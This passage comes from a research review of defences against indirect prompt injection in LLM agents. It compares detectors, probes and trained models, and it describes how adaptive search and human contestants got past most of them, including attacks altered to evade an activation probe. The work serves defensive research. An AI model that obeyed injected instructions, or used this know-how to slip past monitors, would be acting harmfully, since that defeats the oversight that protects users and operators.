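Paraphrasing, the best method on synthetic documents, had almost no effect on attacks here and damaged useful content. One filing gave a division's sales as $380.1 million, up from $263.2 million the year before, and stated how much of the increase came from acquisitions. The paraphrased version said only that revenue had grown substantially, so an agent could no longer calculate the growth rate. Pai concludes that results on synthetic documents do not carry over to real ones. But the second test also used different tasks and injections, so the documents may not explain the whole change.

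PARSE had the lowest attack success rate, but the differences are small in absolute terms. Compared with no defence, it prevented a net 12 successful attacks out of 122 and completed six fewer tasks. Compared with spotlighting, which costs almost nothing, it prevented four more attacks and completed seven fewer tasks. It also needs two to five model calls per document, which together cost about one cent.

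The improvement may also be partly luck. Pai made seven comparisons with the undefended agent, and the more comparisons a study makes, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. PARSE's p-value of 0.014 did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0071 that corrects for this. Only Llama Guard 4 met it, but it reduced the number of completed tasks far more than PARSE did.

The sentence scores show that PARSE can partly recognise camouflage. In the 84 documents with usable records, injected sentences averaged 0.406 and legitimate ones 0.019. Genuine sentences that used words such as "shall" or "must" scored only 0.022, so PARSE was not simply reacting to authoritative language. But only 42% of the injected sentences scored high enough for heavy rewriting.

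The first step is harder to justify because it sent 59% of the documents to ordinary paraphrasing, which had shown no measurable benefit in the same study. Pai did not keep the results of individual trials, so nobody can check whether the protection came entirely from the other 41%.

Pai also identifies, but does not test, two weaknesses that an attacker who knew the design might exploit. Both are in features meant to save money or preserve useful content. The 15.6% therefore applies to an attacker who has not adapted to PARSE, and retests of other published defences show how much adaptation can change such a figure.

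## Twelve defences retested by attackers who adapted to them

Developers have mostly tested their injection defences against existing attacks. In 2025, two groups retested published defences with attacks adapted to each one. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defences they tried, consistently succeeding more than half the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve defences using automated search and a public contest. They released the work in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

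Attack success was originally reported as near zero for most of the twelve defences, but adaptive attacks raised it above 90% for most of them. Six of the defences try to make the model itself more resistant. One of these is Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to ignore injections. Its reported attack success on AgentDojo was 2% with static attacks, but adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The other six are detectors.

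### How the six detectors work

Protect AI's detector, PIGuard and Meta's PromptGuard are trained classifiers, each a small language model of a type called BERT. Google's Model Armor is also a filter, but it is proprietary, so outsiders know less about how it works.

Data Sentinel checks content indirectly. It gives a separate test model a secret string and asks it to repeat the string while ignoring the content. If the content can take over a language model, the test model should fail to repeat the string, and Data Sentinel flags the content when that happens. Its developers trained the test model to be especially sensitive to injections. The method assumes that content able to divert the agent will also divert the test model.

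MELON detects injections from the agent's tool calls. It runs the agent normally and records these calls, then runs the model again on the same tool outputs, with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise them. Suppose a user asks for the total on an invoice, and the email containing the invoice also contains an instruction to forward a file. The second run doesn't include the user's request, so if the model still tries to forward the file, the email probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. This method needs no examples of attacks, but it assumes that an injection has the same effect in both runs.

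### Results of the automated search

Nasr and colleagues ran their search on 80 AgentDojo cases from the office, Slack and travel settings, with up to 800 attempts per case. After each attempt, the attacker saw the agent's response and, for the filters, the detector's score and verdict. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's goal with the detector running. The table shows the results for an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static attack is one of AgentDojo's standard ones, and the last column leaves out cases where the search never succeeded.

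| Detector | Tasks completed with no attack | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard did best on all four models in the study, lowering adaptive attack success by 26 to 39 points compared with the same model without a detector. Model Armor lowered it by 10 to 19 points, and PromptGuard by no more than six.

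The static results alone would have misled a buyer. PIGuard and MELON both stopped every static attack on Gemini, yet adaptive search succeeded in most cases against both. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded even without a detector, so a detector that did nothing would have scored perfectly on a static test. Adaptive search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases, both without a defence and with PromptGuard added.

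To find out how much MELON depended on secrecy, Nasr and colleagues attacked it on Llama 3.3 70B with and without knowledge of its design. A search run without that knowledge succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find injections that caused the harmful call only in the normal run. Using that knowledge raised the rate to 95%. Keeping the design secret would therefore have prevented only a minority of the attacks.

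The test of Data Sentinel involved no tools. A model had to do one classification job, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative, while the attacker tried to make it do another, such as spotting spam, without being caught by the detector. The attacker succeeded in every case, and the model did the attacker's job with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Here too the attacker got generous feedback, including how likely the test model was to repeat the secret.

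Data Sentinel's developers had supplemented static tests with hand-adapted attacks and an existing optimisation method, and had reported almost no misses. A defence that passes one adaptive test can therefore still fail a stronger one.

### The human contest

More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired an ordinary AgentDojo task with an attacker's goal, and contestants wrote the text that the agent would read. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then try again. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

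Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted. For every combination, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people could attempt each challenge and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

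The contest also produced success rates per submission, with and without each defence, but these are hard to interpret. With PromptGuard, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter that only removes text is unlikely to make attacks work better, so the rise probably reflects differences in who took part and how much practice they had. MELON's results looked more favourable, with the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning falling from 11.1% to 0.4%, although contestants still found 69 successful attacks against MELON overall. Each defence faced only one pair of tasks in these comparisons.

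In the Protect AI scenario, the listed success rate against GPT-5 is 0.0% both with and without the detector, which seems to conflict with the claim that contestants beat every challenge. A few successes among many submissions could have been rounded down to zero, but Nasr and colleagues do not explain the figure.

### Why stricter thresholds were not a way out

Lowering a detector's threshold catches missed attacks only if they score higher than most harmless content. Many successful injections in the study did not look harmful or openly contradict the user, and Nasr and colleagues argue that the filters could not flag them without many more false alarms. An attacker who sees the scores can also keep searching until an injection falls below the new threshold.

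*Confidently Wrong* supports this argument with evidence from a weaker attacker. In the paper, Biswas tested Protect AI's detector and two versions of PromptGuard against a program that reworded injections without access to the detectors' internals. The detectors missed nearly all of the reworded injections and again scored them as almost certainly harmless, so a moderately lower threshold would have caught few of them. However, rewording also made the injections less likely to work on the target models, whereas the injections found by Nasr and colleagues' search usually escaped the detector and still controlled the agent.

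In a controlled experiment, Biswas varied the wording of instructions separately from their placement in documents and confirmed that the scores depend mainly on harmful wording, a problem that no choice of threshold can fix.

Nasr and colleagues do not report false-positive rates directly, but their appendix gives the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack. That share falls when a detector blocks harmless content. On Gemini, Protect AI and PIGuard each reduced it from 74% to 39%. The agent lost nearly half the tasks it could otherwise do, which left little room to make either filter stricter. PromptGuard lowered the share by only two points, but it stopped very few attacks, even static ones.

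*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off between two versions of PromptGuard on a test set of web pages. The first version caught 32.1% of the attacks, and its accuracy figures imply that it flagged about 17% of harmless pages. The second caught only 9.4% but flagged no harmless pages.

How much a filter reduces an agent's performance also varies between studies. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured a loss of only two points from PIGuard on AgentDojo, and *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no loss on one small model. *AutoDojo*, however, found a drop of 35 points, as did Nasr and colleagues on Gemini. The reasons are unclear, but the studies used different models and may have handled flagged content differently. Operators should measure the loss on their own agents before choosing a threshold.

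Even when an alarm is correct, dropping the flagged tool output also removes whatever the user needed from it. When He and colleagues ran five static attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, PIGuard reduced attack success from 33.3% to 3.3%, but the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 44.5% to 33.8%.

### How realistic the attackers were

The search had an unrealistic advantage, because an attacker who plants text on a web page normally sees neither the detector's score nor the agent's reaction. But anyone can download the three classifiers and practise on them. The contestants produced hundreds of successful attacks without seeing detector scores, though they watched the agent work and could retry freely.

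Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, regardless of cost. They argue that a defence that fails after a day of attack on a cluster of processors is not secure. Assuming a strong attacker is standard in computer security, where designers take it that the attacker knows the system. A company may reasonably care about cost as well, since a detector that makes attacks more expensive could stop many of them.

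The detectors slowed the search, but not by much. PIGuard raised the median number of attempts on Gemini from 13 to 46, and MELON raised it on GPT-5 Mini from 58 to 110. An automated program with a copy of the system to practise on can easily make that many attempts. Someone who must send each one to a real inbox would struggle to, because even one failure might alert the victim. The adaptive success rates therefore overstate the danger from a stranger with one chance, while a patient attacker is more dangerous than the static rates suggest.

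Another objection is that companies use several defences together, while the study mostly tested them one at a time. Nasr and colleagues report that attacks still worked against combined detectors, but they give no figures for those combinations. When they added detectors to Meta SecAlign, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 96% against the model alone to 82% with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard. Combining defences helped, but an attacker with enough attempts still succeeded in most cases.

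The researchers still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Their figures support this for PIGuard and MELON, which blocked all the static attacks on Gemini. Protect AI blocked about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and Model Armor and PromptGuard blocked hardly any. A company that buys a filter only to stop careless attackers should still check that it stops them.

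### Detectors tested adaptively since then

Some newer detectors have done better in their developers' own tests. AgentWatcher, by Wang and colleagues, bases its judgment on more information than the older filters had. When an agent proposes an action, AgentWatcher finds the passages most responsible for it using a language model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each part of the input influences the output. It keeps three short passages by default. A second language model then reads them alongside the user's request and the proposed action, and applies written rules about what counts as an injection. Under one rule, instructions that are necessary for the user's task don't count.

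With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, AgentWatcher reduced the success rates of two static AgentDojo attacks from 22% to 1% and 0%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 73% to 71%. In the same tests, PIGuard left attack success at 6% and 8%, and Data Sentinel at 14% and 13%. AgentWatcher also kept attack success low when Wang and colleagues tested it against hand-designed and automated adaptive attacks, but they caution that strong adaptive attacks remain hard to resist.

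The extra information probably explains some of the improvement. But each check takes about eight seconds, so Wang and colleagues recommend running AgentWatcher only before risky actions. An operator then has to know in advance which actions are risky.

A language model that reads an attacker's text can itself be manipulated by an injection. Cao and colleagues designed WARD, a detector for agents that browse the web, to address this problem. It reads the user's request, the page's code and a screenshot. They first trained it on about 177,000 harmless and malicious examples, then on examples designed to manipulate the detector. In the last stage, an automated attacker repeatedly searched for injections that WARD missed, and the researchers retrained WARD on them.

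Cao and colleagues report that WARD caught nearly all attacks in test sets it had not been trained on, with few false alarms, and that it withstood adaptive attacks on unfamiliar websites. The adaptive test is more convincing than one using fixed attacks, but the same team built the detector and chose the attackers. Data Sentinel was also trained against an adapting attacker, and it looked strong until outsiders tested it.

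Other groups have begun to include adaptive tests. Chen and colleagues' browser benchmark has one that starts from injections found on real pages and revises those that fail. The evaluation of *BASIS* (2026), a detector based on attention signals, covers eight types of attack, including adaptive ones.

Even an adaptive test can be too weak to show whether a defence is robust. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injection, reports testing its models with PISmith, a published attack tool. For most combinations of model and defence, PISmith never found a successful attack to learn from, so it could not improve. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and leaves the question open. A low attack success rate is stronger evidence of robustness when the same attacker has succeeded against comparable systems.

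### The finding that more attack data can mean a weaker defence

PISmith also features in research on whether developers can harden an agent by training it on collected attacks. In three of four tests, He and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology found that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack. Zorz (2026) reported the finding in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, published in Help Net Security on 20 November 2026.

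He and colleagues studied a common way of preparing agents for release, in which a developer runs an automated attack tool against its own agent, keeps the injections that work and trains the agent to resist them. They ran two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against two small models on 560 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the pairs and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The rates were much closer on Llama 3.1 8B, at 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer.

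They then trained each model on each collection in two ways. Supervised training taught the agent to copy actions recorded when no attack was present. Reinforcement learning let the agent act for itself and rewarded it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. The researchers tested every resulting agent on 40 AgentDojo cases with one static and two adaptive attacks, none of them used in training. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks, with the number of hijacked cases in brackets.

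| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |

PISmith's collections were larger on both models, with 7,132 attacks compared with 4,282 on Qwen and 1,783 compared with 1,671 on Llama. The agents trained on them did worse in three of the four rows. But two of those three differences are only one or two cases, and the Llama collections were almost the same size, so the claim depends mostly on the first row. According to Zorz, the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates apply to known weak spots. The comparison is also between two trained agents, so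 it does not show that training on PISmith's attacks left an agent worse off than no training.

He and colleagues suggest that the tools kept finding the same attack in different words. Each success earns a reward, so once one technique works, training does little to push a tool towards another. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had noticed that superficial changes could satisfy them.

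To check this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack diverted the agent, without details such as names and account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a small set of basic techniques and scored how well those techniques explained a separate group of attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If a tool kept discovering new techniques, its score should have risen as its collection grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the early rounds.

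They then built a tool that earned an extra reward for techniques it had not used before. Its score reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. It also produced the largest collections, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama. The agents trained on them were the hardest to hijack in all four settings, so a large collection is evidently not harmful in itself. The highest success rate fell to 20.0% on Qwen and 10.0% on Llama with reinforcement learning, and to 2.5% and 5.0% with supervised training.

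The evidence fits the explanation about repetition but does not rule out others, because the three tools also differed in other ways, including how they sampled attacks. The scores also relied on a language model's judgement and on one family of test attacks. A more direct test would compare agents trained on the same collection with and without its near-duplicates. *REPLICANT* reported a similar benefit from variety in malware detection, which makes the explanation more plausible.

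He et al. trained agents, but classifiers that detect attacks also learn from known attacks and could have the same weakness. A vendor's claim to have trained on thousands of successful attacks would be more informative if the vendor also stated how many different techniques those attacks used. Meta SecAlign's failure against adaptive search also suggests that variety matters, since its developers had trained it on a limited range of attacks.

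Supervised training made agents resistant to attacks partly by making them less useful. Llama completed 40.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training, but only 15.5% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 16.5% after training on PISmith's. The complete method, PIPETTE, avoided this loss by giving the agent more detailed feedback and teaching it to check that each action serves the user's request. With PIPETTE, Llama completed 41.2% of tasks and Qwen completed 65.0%, up from 61.9%.

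PIPETTE also held up fairly well against attackers who made about 250 attempts per case. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the stronger of the two adaptive attacks succeeded in 92.5% of cases before training and 10% afterwards. On Qwen3.6-27B, its success rate fell from 70% to 5%. However, the attacker was a small model with 4 billion parameters, and the researchers gave it no information about PIPETTE. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that more capable attackers did much better. They also found that adaptive attacks still worked on recent models that had resisted nearly all the attacks from a public contest, at least with external safeguards switched off.

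## Probes that read the agent's internal state

An activation probe examines the numbers that a language model computes while it processes an injection. The attacker controls these numbers only indirectly, but can freely choose the wording that a text filter checks.

### From hidden state to alarm

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that feeds into the next layer. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. A token's hidden state depends on the text before it, so the state at the last token before the agent replies can reflect both the user's request and the tool output.

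Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, then adds up the results. If h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b a constant, then

score = w · h + b

Developers fit w and b to labelled examples so that the score is high when the agent has just read an injection. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability, and the probe flags the text if the probability passes a threshold, often 0.5. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, and that the weights w were 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 and the constant b was −0.5. The score would be 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.0. That gives a probability of about 0.73, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the text.

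The agent's model already computes the hidden states that a probe reads, so the probe adds very little computation. This makes it practical as a first filter that passes suspicious outputs to a slower second check.

An injection works only by changing what the model does, and that change must pass through the hidden states before it appears as an action. If an attacker rewrites an instruction as office chatter but the model still treats it as a request, a probe might detect that. The model calculates its hidden states from its context, so they can't contain information that the context lacks. But a probe has an advantage over most text filters because the context includes the user's request and the model has already interpreted the text. This may not help against the false statements that Zhang and colleagues tested, since a model could process a false refund amount exactly like a true one.

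### TaskTracker

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) introduced TaskTracker, a probe that measures how a model reacts to outside data, in *Get my drift?*. They thought defining what counts as an instruction, or as a malicious one, would be too difficult and error-prone. TaskTracker records the model's hidden states at the last token after the model has processed the user's request, and again after it has also processed the outside data. It subtracts the first set from the second, and a linear classifier uses the difference to predict whether the data has given the model a new task.

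The researchers built more than 500,000 examples by inserting unrelated tasks into paragraphs from question-answering datasets. The training tasks were harmless, such as trivia questions, while the test also included malicious instructions and attempts to break a model's safety rules. TaskTracker's AUROC on these unfamiliar tasks exceeded 0.99 for all six models. It responded to more than vocabulary, since it flagged questions phrased as direct instructions more than the same questions occurring naturally in a text. The signal also weakened considerably when the researchers told the model in the prompt that the text contained instructions it should ignore.

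The test was static, and each example had one request followed by one block of data. An agent's conversation is longer, so a probe has more chances to respond to something other than what it is meant to detect.

### Passing the usual test without detecting injections

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that linear probes trained on agents in AgentDojo had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out data. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, published in October 2026, Kaan Kale and Sriram Vishwanath examined what such scores mean, using about 23,000 AgentDojo runs from each of six open models.

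The usual test compares moments just after an agent has read injected text with other moments from the same attacked runs. The other moments come earlier or later in the conversation, often when the agent has read less text, so a probe can score well by detecting the stage of the conversation rather than the injection.

Kale and Vishwanath compared the probes with a classifier that had no access to the model or to the words in the conversation. It used only seven statistics, four describing the position in the conversation, such as the step number, and three measuring the length of the prompt and the tool outputs. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00, so the test could hardly distinguish them from a classifier that cannot detect injections. The classifier scored well because injections in the AgentDojo benchmark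 arrive at predictable moments and usually make the tool output longer.

The researchers then compared each attack with two harmless cases:

- **A clean twin** is the same moment of the same task without the injection.
- **A look-alike** has the same position and formatting as the attack but contains a harmless notice, for example that a meeting has moved.

The AUROC of the seven statistics fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 against clean twins. The standard probes had a median AUROC of 0.87, so they detected something about the injection itself. But at the default threshold of 0.5, they also flagged 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes.

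### Training with matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath's remedy was to add clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as harmless examples, which they call matched negatives. A probe can't use position to tell an attack from its twin, or formatting to tell it from its look-alike. They also added the other moments from attack-free runs, and labelled some of the attackers' requests as attacks even with the formatting removed.

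The table gives medians over the six models. Every column except the last uses the default threshold. The last column uses a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, and counts only attacks that the agent carried out.

| Applications and probe | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged | Successful attacks flagged, stricter threshold |
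|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: standard probe | 80% | 98% | 98% | 79% |
| Familiar: new classifier, standard data | 59% | 95% | 97% | 91% |
| Familiar: new classifier, matched negatives | 17% | 11% | 96% | 95% |
| New: standard probe | 70% | 94% | 95% | 80% |
| New: new classifier, standard data | 39% | 81% | 89% | 69% |
| New: new classifier, matched negatives | 6% | 10% | 58% | 82% |

In familiar applications, most of the improvement from 79% to 95% came from fitting the classifier differently, since the new classifier reached 91% on the old data. Matched negatives mainly reduced false alarms. The comparison of successful attacks used only 48 to 163 attacks per model. The gain over the standard probe was statistically clear for three of the six models.

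In a separate comparison, adding clean twins to the training data cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other positions cut them only to 45%. A developer therefore needs attack-free runs of the same tasks, because other harmless text won't work as well. Training on look-alikes also only partly fixed the false alarms caused by formatting. The look-alikes all used one attack format, and when the researchers put harmless notices into two other formats, the improved probe still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications.

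False alarms cost money because each one triggers a second check. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that for a million tool outputs, 1% of them attacks, the standard probe would trigger 315,000 checks at the default threshold and the improved probe 74,000. At one second per check, that is about 88 hours and 21 hours. With the stricter threshold, each probe would trigger only about 20,000 checks. An operator could therefore avoid most of the checks by setting the threshold on normal traffic, although the standard probe would then miss more attacks.

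### New applications and plain text

In new applications, the improved probe still raised few false alarms but flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, partly because its scores were lower overall. It separated plain-text attacks from clean twins better than the standard probe did, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78. But even with a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the improved probe flagged 74% of successful attacks, while the standard probe flagged 87%.

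Results also varied greatly between models. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, the improved probe caught 96% of attacks on Qwen3-8B but only 31% on Qwen3.5-9B. Some of these misses matter less because, on four of the six models, the agent obeyed far fewer of the attacks the probe missed than of those it caught.

Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple text filter that counted words and word pairs in the latest tool output. In familiar applications, with the same matched data, it flagged a median of 100% of successful attacks at the stricter threshold and 4% of look-alikes at the default one. It matched or beat the probe without access to the model. In new applications, the filter caught 87% of successful attacks with a threshold set on local traffic. With the threshold carried over from training, it caught 38%, compared with 82% for the probe. At the default threshold, it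 flagged no plain-text attacks in new applications. The probe's main advantages were therefore that its threshold carried over better and that it depended less on formatting.

These plain-text attacks were undisguised commands, such as an order to send money to a given account. AgentDojo also reuses the same attacker accounts within each application, so detectors may have partly learned to recognise account numbers. Kale and Vishwanath tested no adaptive attackers, so their results provide little evidence of how well a probe would detect a well-disguised injection.

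### Typing errors and the position of the probe

Even without an attacker, small changes in a text can affect a probe much more than they affect the model's answer. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested a probe that read Llama 3.1 8B and classified users' messages as malicious or harmless. About three ordinary typing errors per message cut the probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false-positive rate, while its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

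The errors did so much damage because the probe read the hidden state at only one token. A typo changed the direction of the hidden state at its own position by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Errors near the end of a message therefore distorted the state the probe read. Probes that read every position lost half a point or less.

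Reading more positions helped less when the errors were spread throughout the text. With a typo in every second word, the two best designs, which gave some positions more influence than others, lost about 3.8 and 3.9 points. The single-position probe lost 6.9 points, and a design that averaged all positions equally lost 16.8.

David and colleagues also tried two repairs that kept the single-position probe. Retraining it on messages with typos left a loss of 3.7 points. Adding a short, fixed text after the message and reading the hidden state at the end of that text left a loss of only 0.6 points, because the typos were then further from the position being read. The software discards the added text before the model replies, so the reply does not change.

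Unfamiliar data was a bigger problem than typos. When the researchers left one of their 29 datasets out of training and tested on it, the average AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe's design, even without typos. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) asked whether the added text could also help with unfamiliar data. They tried several versions of the text on 13 benchmarks and three families of models, always testing the probe on datasets it had not trained on.

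Asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the probe's average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, where it was already near its ceiling. The request helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Using the meaningless labels A and B instead worked about as well, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. On Llama, telling the model only to read the message carefully did not help. David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify produces most of the gain, and that naming the categories matters mainly when the operator tolerates very few false alarms.

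These are improvements in ordinary accuracy on unfamiliar data. Neither study tested an attacker who optimised a message against the probe.

### Predicting whether the model will obey

A probe that detects the presence of an injection will also flag attacks the model would have ignored. In Kale and Vishwanath's runs, agents carried out only 9% to 30% of the formatted attacks. If the software rejects every flagged input, users lose answers that would have been safe.

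*BASIS*, by Qin, Zhu and colleagues, tries to avoid this with two linear probes. One estimates whether an injection is present and the other whether the model will obey it, and BASIS rejects the input only when both exceed their thresholds. The probes read attention weights instead of hidden states. Each layer contains many attention heads, which distribute attention over the earlier text. For each head, BASIS measures how the last token's attention divides between the developer's instructions and the outside data:

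ρ = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data)

A head that gives 0.6 of its attention to the instructions and 0.2 to the data has a ratio of 0.75. If an injection changes those shares to 0.3 and 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.375.

In static tests on six models and four tasks, including translation and summarising, the presence probe had a perfect AUROC. The second probe prevented most unnecessary rejections. On a sentiment-classification task, the presence probe alone rejected every attack that Qwen3-8B would have resisted. With both probes, the share of these attacks rejected fell to between 0% and 12.4%, depending on how the developer worded the instructions, and no more than 3.8% of all attacks got through and succeeded.

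In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer at which a model settles on obeying an injection. They took runs in which a model had obeyed and replaced its hidden state at one layer with the average state from runs in which it had resisted. In the early layers of Qwen3-4B this made little difference, but at layer 24 it made the model resist about nine times in ten. A probe at that layer was also the best detector they compared. On a test that included 100 harmless queries that used vocabulary typical of injections, its AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.888 at layer 1, 0.892 at layer 36 and 0.709 for a text classifier from Protect AI. When the researchers disguised attacks by replacing letters with digits, the layer 1 probe caught only 13.3% of them, while the probes at layers 24 and 36 caught them all.

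Most of this evidence comes from single messages typed by a user. In small tests on agents, the researchers could still detect an injection in a tool result perfectly. But a probe for whether the agent would obey the injection had an AUROC of only 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.54 on AgentDojo, and replacing hidden states in these tests had no more effect than a random change of the same size. The researchers think an agent's decision forms over many generated tokens. BASIS's success at predicting obedience in short, single-step tasks may therefore not carry over to agents.

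### Attacks aimed at the probe

Wen and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access to the layer 24 probe. The attacker altered attacks to lower the probe's score while ensuring the model still followed them. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Original attacks | Attacks altered to evade the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 24 probe | 100% | 47.5% |
| Protect AI text classifier | 62.5% | 60.0% |

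The result shows that a model can obey an instruction without a probe detecting it. A linear probe measures one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the model evidently has other ways to represent an instruction it will follow.

BASIS resisted attacks better in its developers' adaptive tests, though these covered only one model, one task and 50 attacks per condition. The attacker could see the probes' scores. In the hardest case, which targeted the obedience probe, the detection rate on successful attacks fell from 94.0% to 73.3%. The share of attacks that got past BASIS and controlled the model rose from 0.6% to 24.0%. Without a defence, 90.0% of attacks controlled the model. In the other three conditions, BASIS blocked every attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

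Those three zeros may reflect weak attacks more than a strong defence, because a better search might find a way past the probes. BASIS also raises an alarm only when both probes fire, so an attacker has to fool only one of them.

### Combining a probe with a text classifier

A defender who wants to catch more attacks can reverse that rule and raise an alarm if either detector flags an item. This could work for a probe and a text classifier because, in Wen and colleagues' study, alterations that halved the probe's detection rate barely affected the classifier. Together they would have caught at least the 60% of attacks that the classifier caught alone, and 79% if their misses were independent (1 − 0.525 × 0.40). The study does not report how much the misses overlapped, and the combined false-positive rate could be as high as 10%.

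The attacker in this experiment was not trying to fool the text classifier. The result shows that a disguise made for one detector may fail against another, but it does not show that an attacker targeting both would fail. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search usually beat a Protect AI detector when the search targeted it. Adding a probe leaves the attacker fewer usable texts, but some may still get past both detectors.

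The best evidence on attackers who faced several kinds of detector comes from a public contest that ran in two phases from December 2024 to April 2025 (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*). The 839 participants wrote emails meant to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. They knew how the defences worked and could retry without penalty. They produced 208,095 distinct texts, including many that read like ordinary work email.

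On the level where contestants had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60.0% of teams beat the text classifier, 44.0% beat TaskTracker and 31.8% beat a language model acting as judge. Only 16.6% beat all the defences at once, including spotlighting. The contest's versions of TaskTracker read open models such as Phi-3, so on this level the probe read a different model from the one under attack. A company that rents its agent's model could do the same, but it would have to pay to run the second model.

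Afterwards, the organisers ran the detectors on all 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool. The last column of the table shows what each pair of detectors would have caught if the two missed attacks independently.

| Detectors | Attacks detected | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.4% | |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 76.1% | |
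| TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 88.1% | |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 92.4% | 95.3% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 and on Phi-4 | 92.7% | 97.2% |

The text classifier and the Phi-3 probe missed attacks nearly independently. The classifier caught 54% of the attacks that the probe missed, compared with 60.4% of all attacks. The Phi-3 and Phi-4 probes shared more misses, as expected of detectors with the same design. Even so, adding the Phi-3 probe to the Phi-4 probe helped about as much as adding the classifier, because the Phi-3 probe was a stronger detector than the classifier. A defender choosing a second detector has to consider both how good it is and how different it is from the first. The language-model judge alone caught 99.4% of attacks, and adding the other three detectors raised this only to 99.8%.

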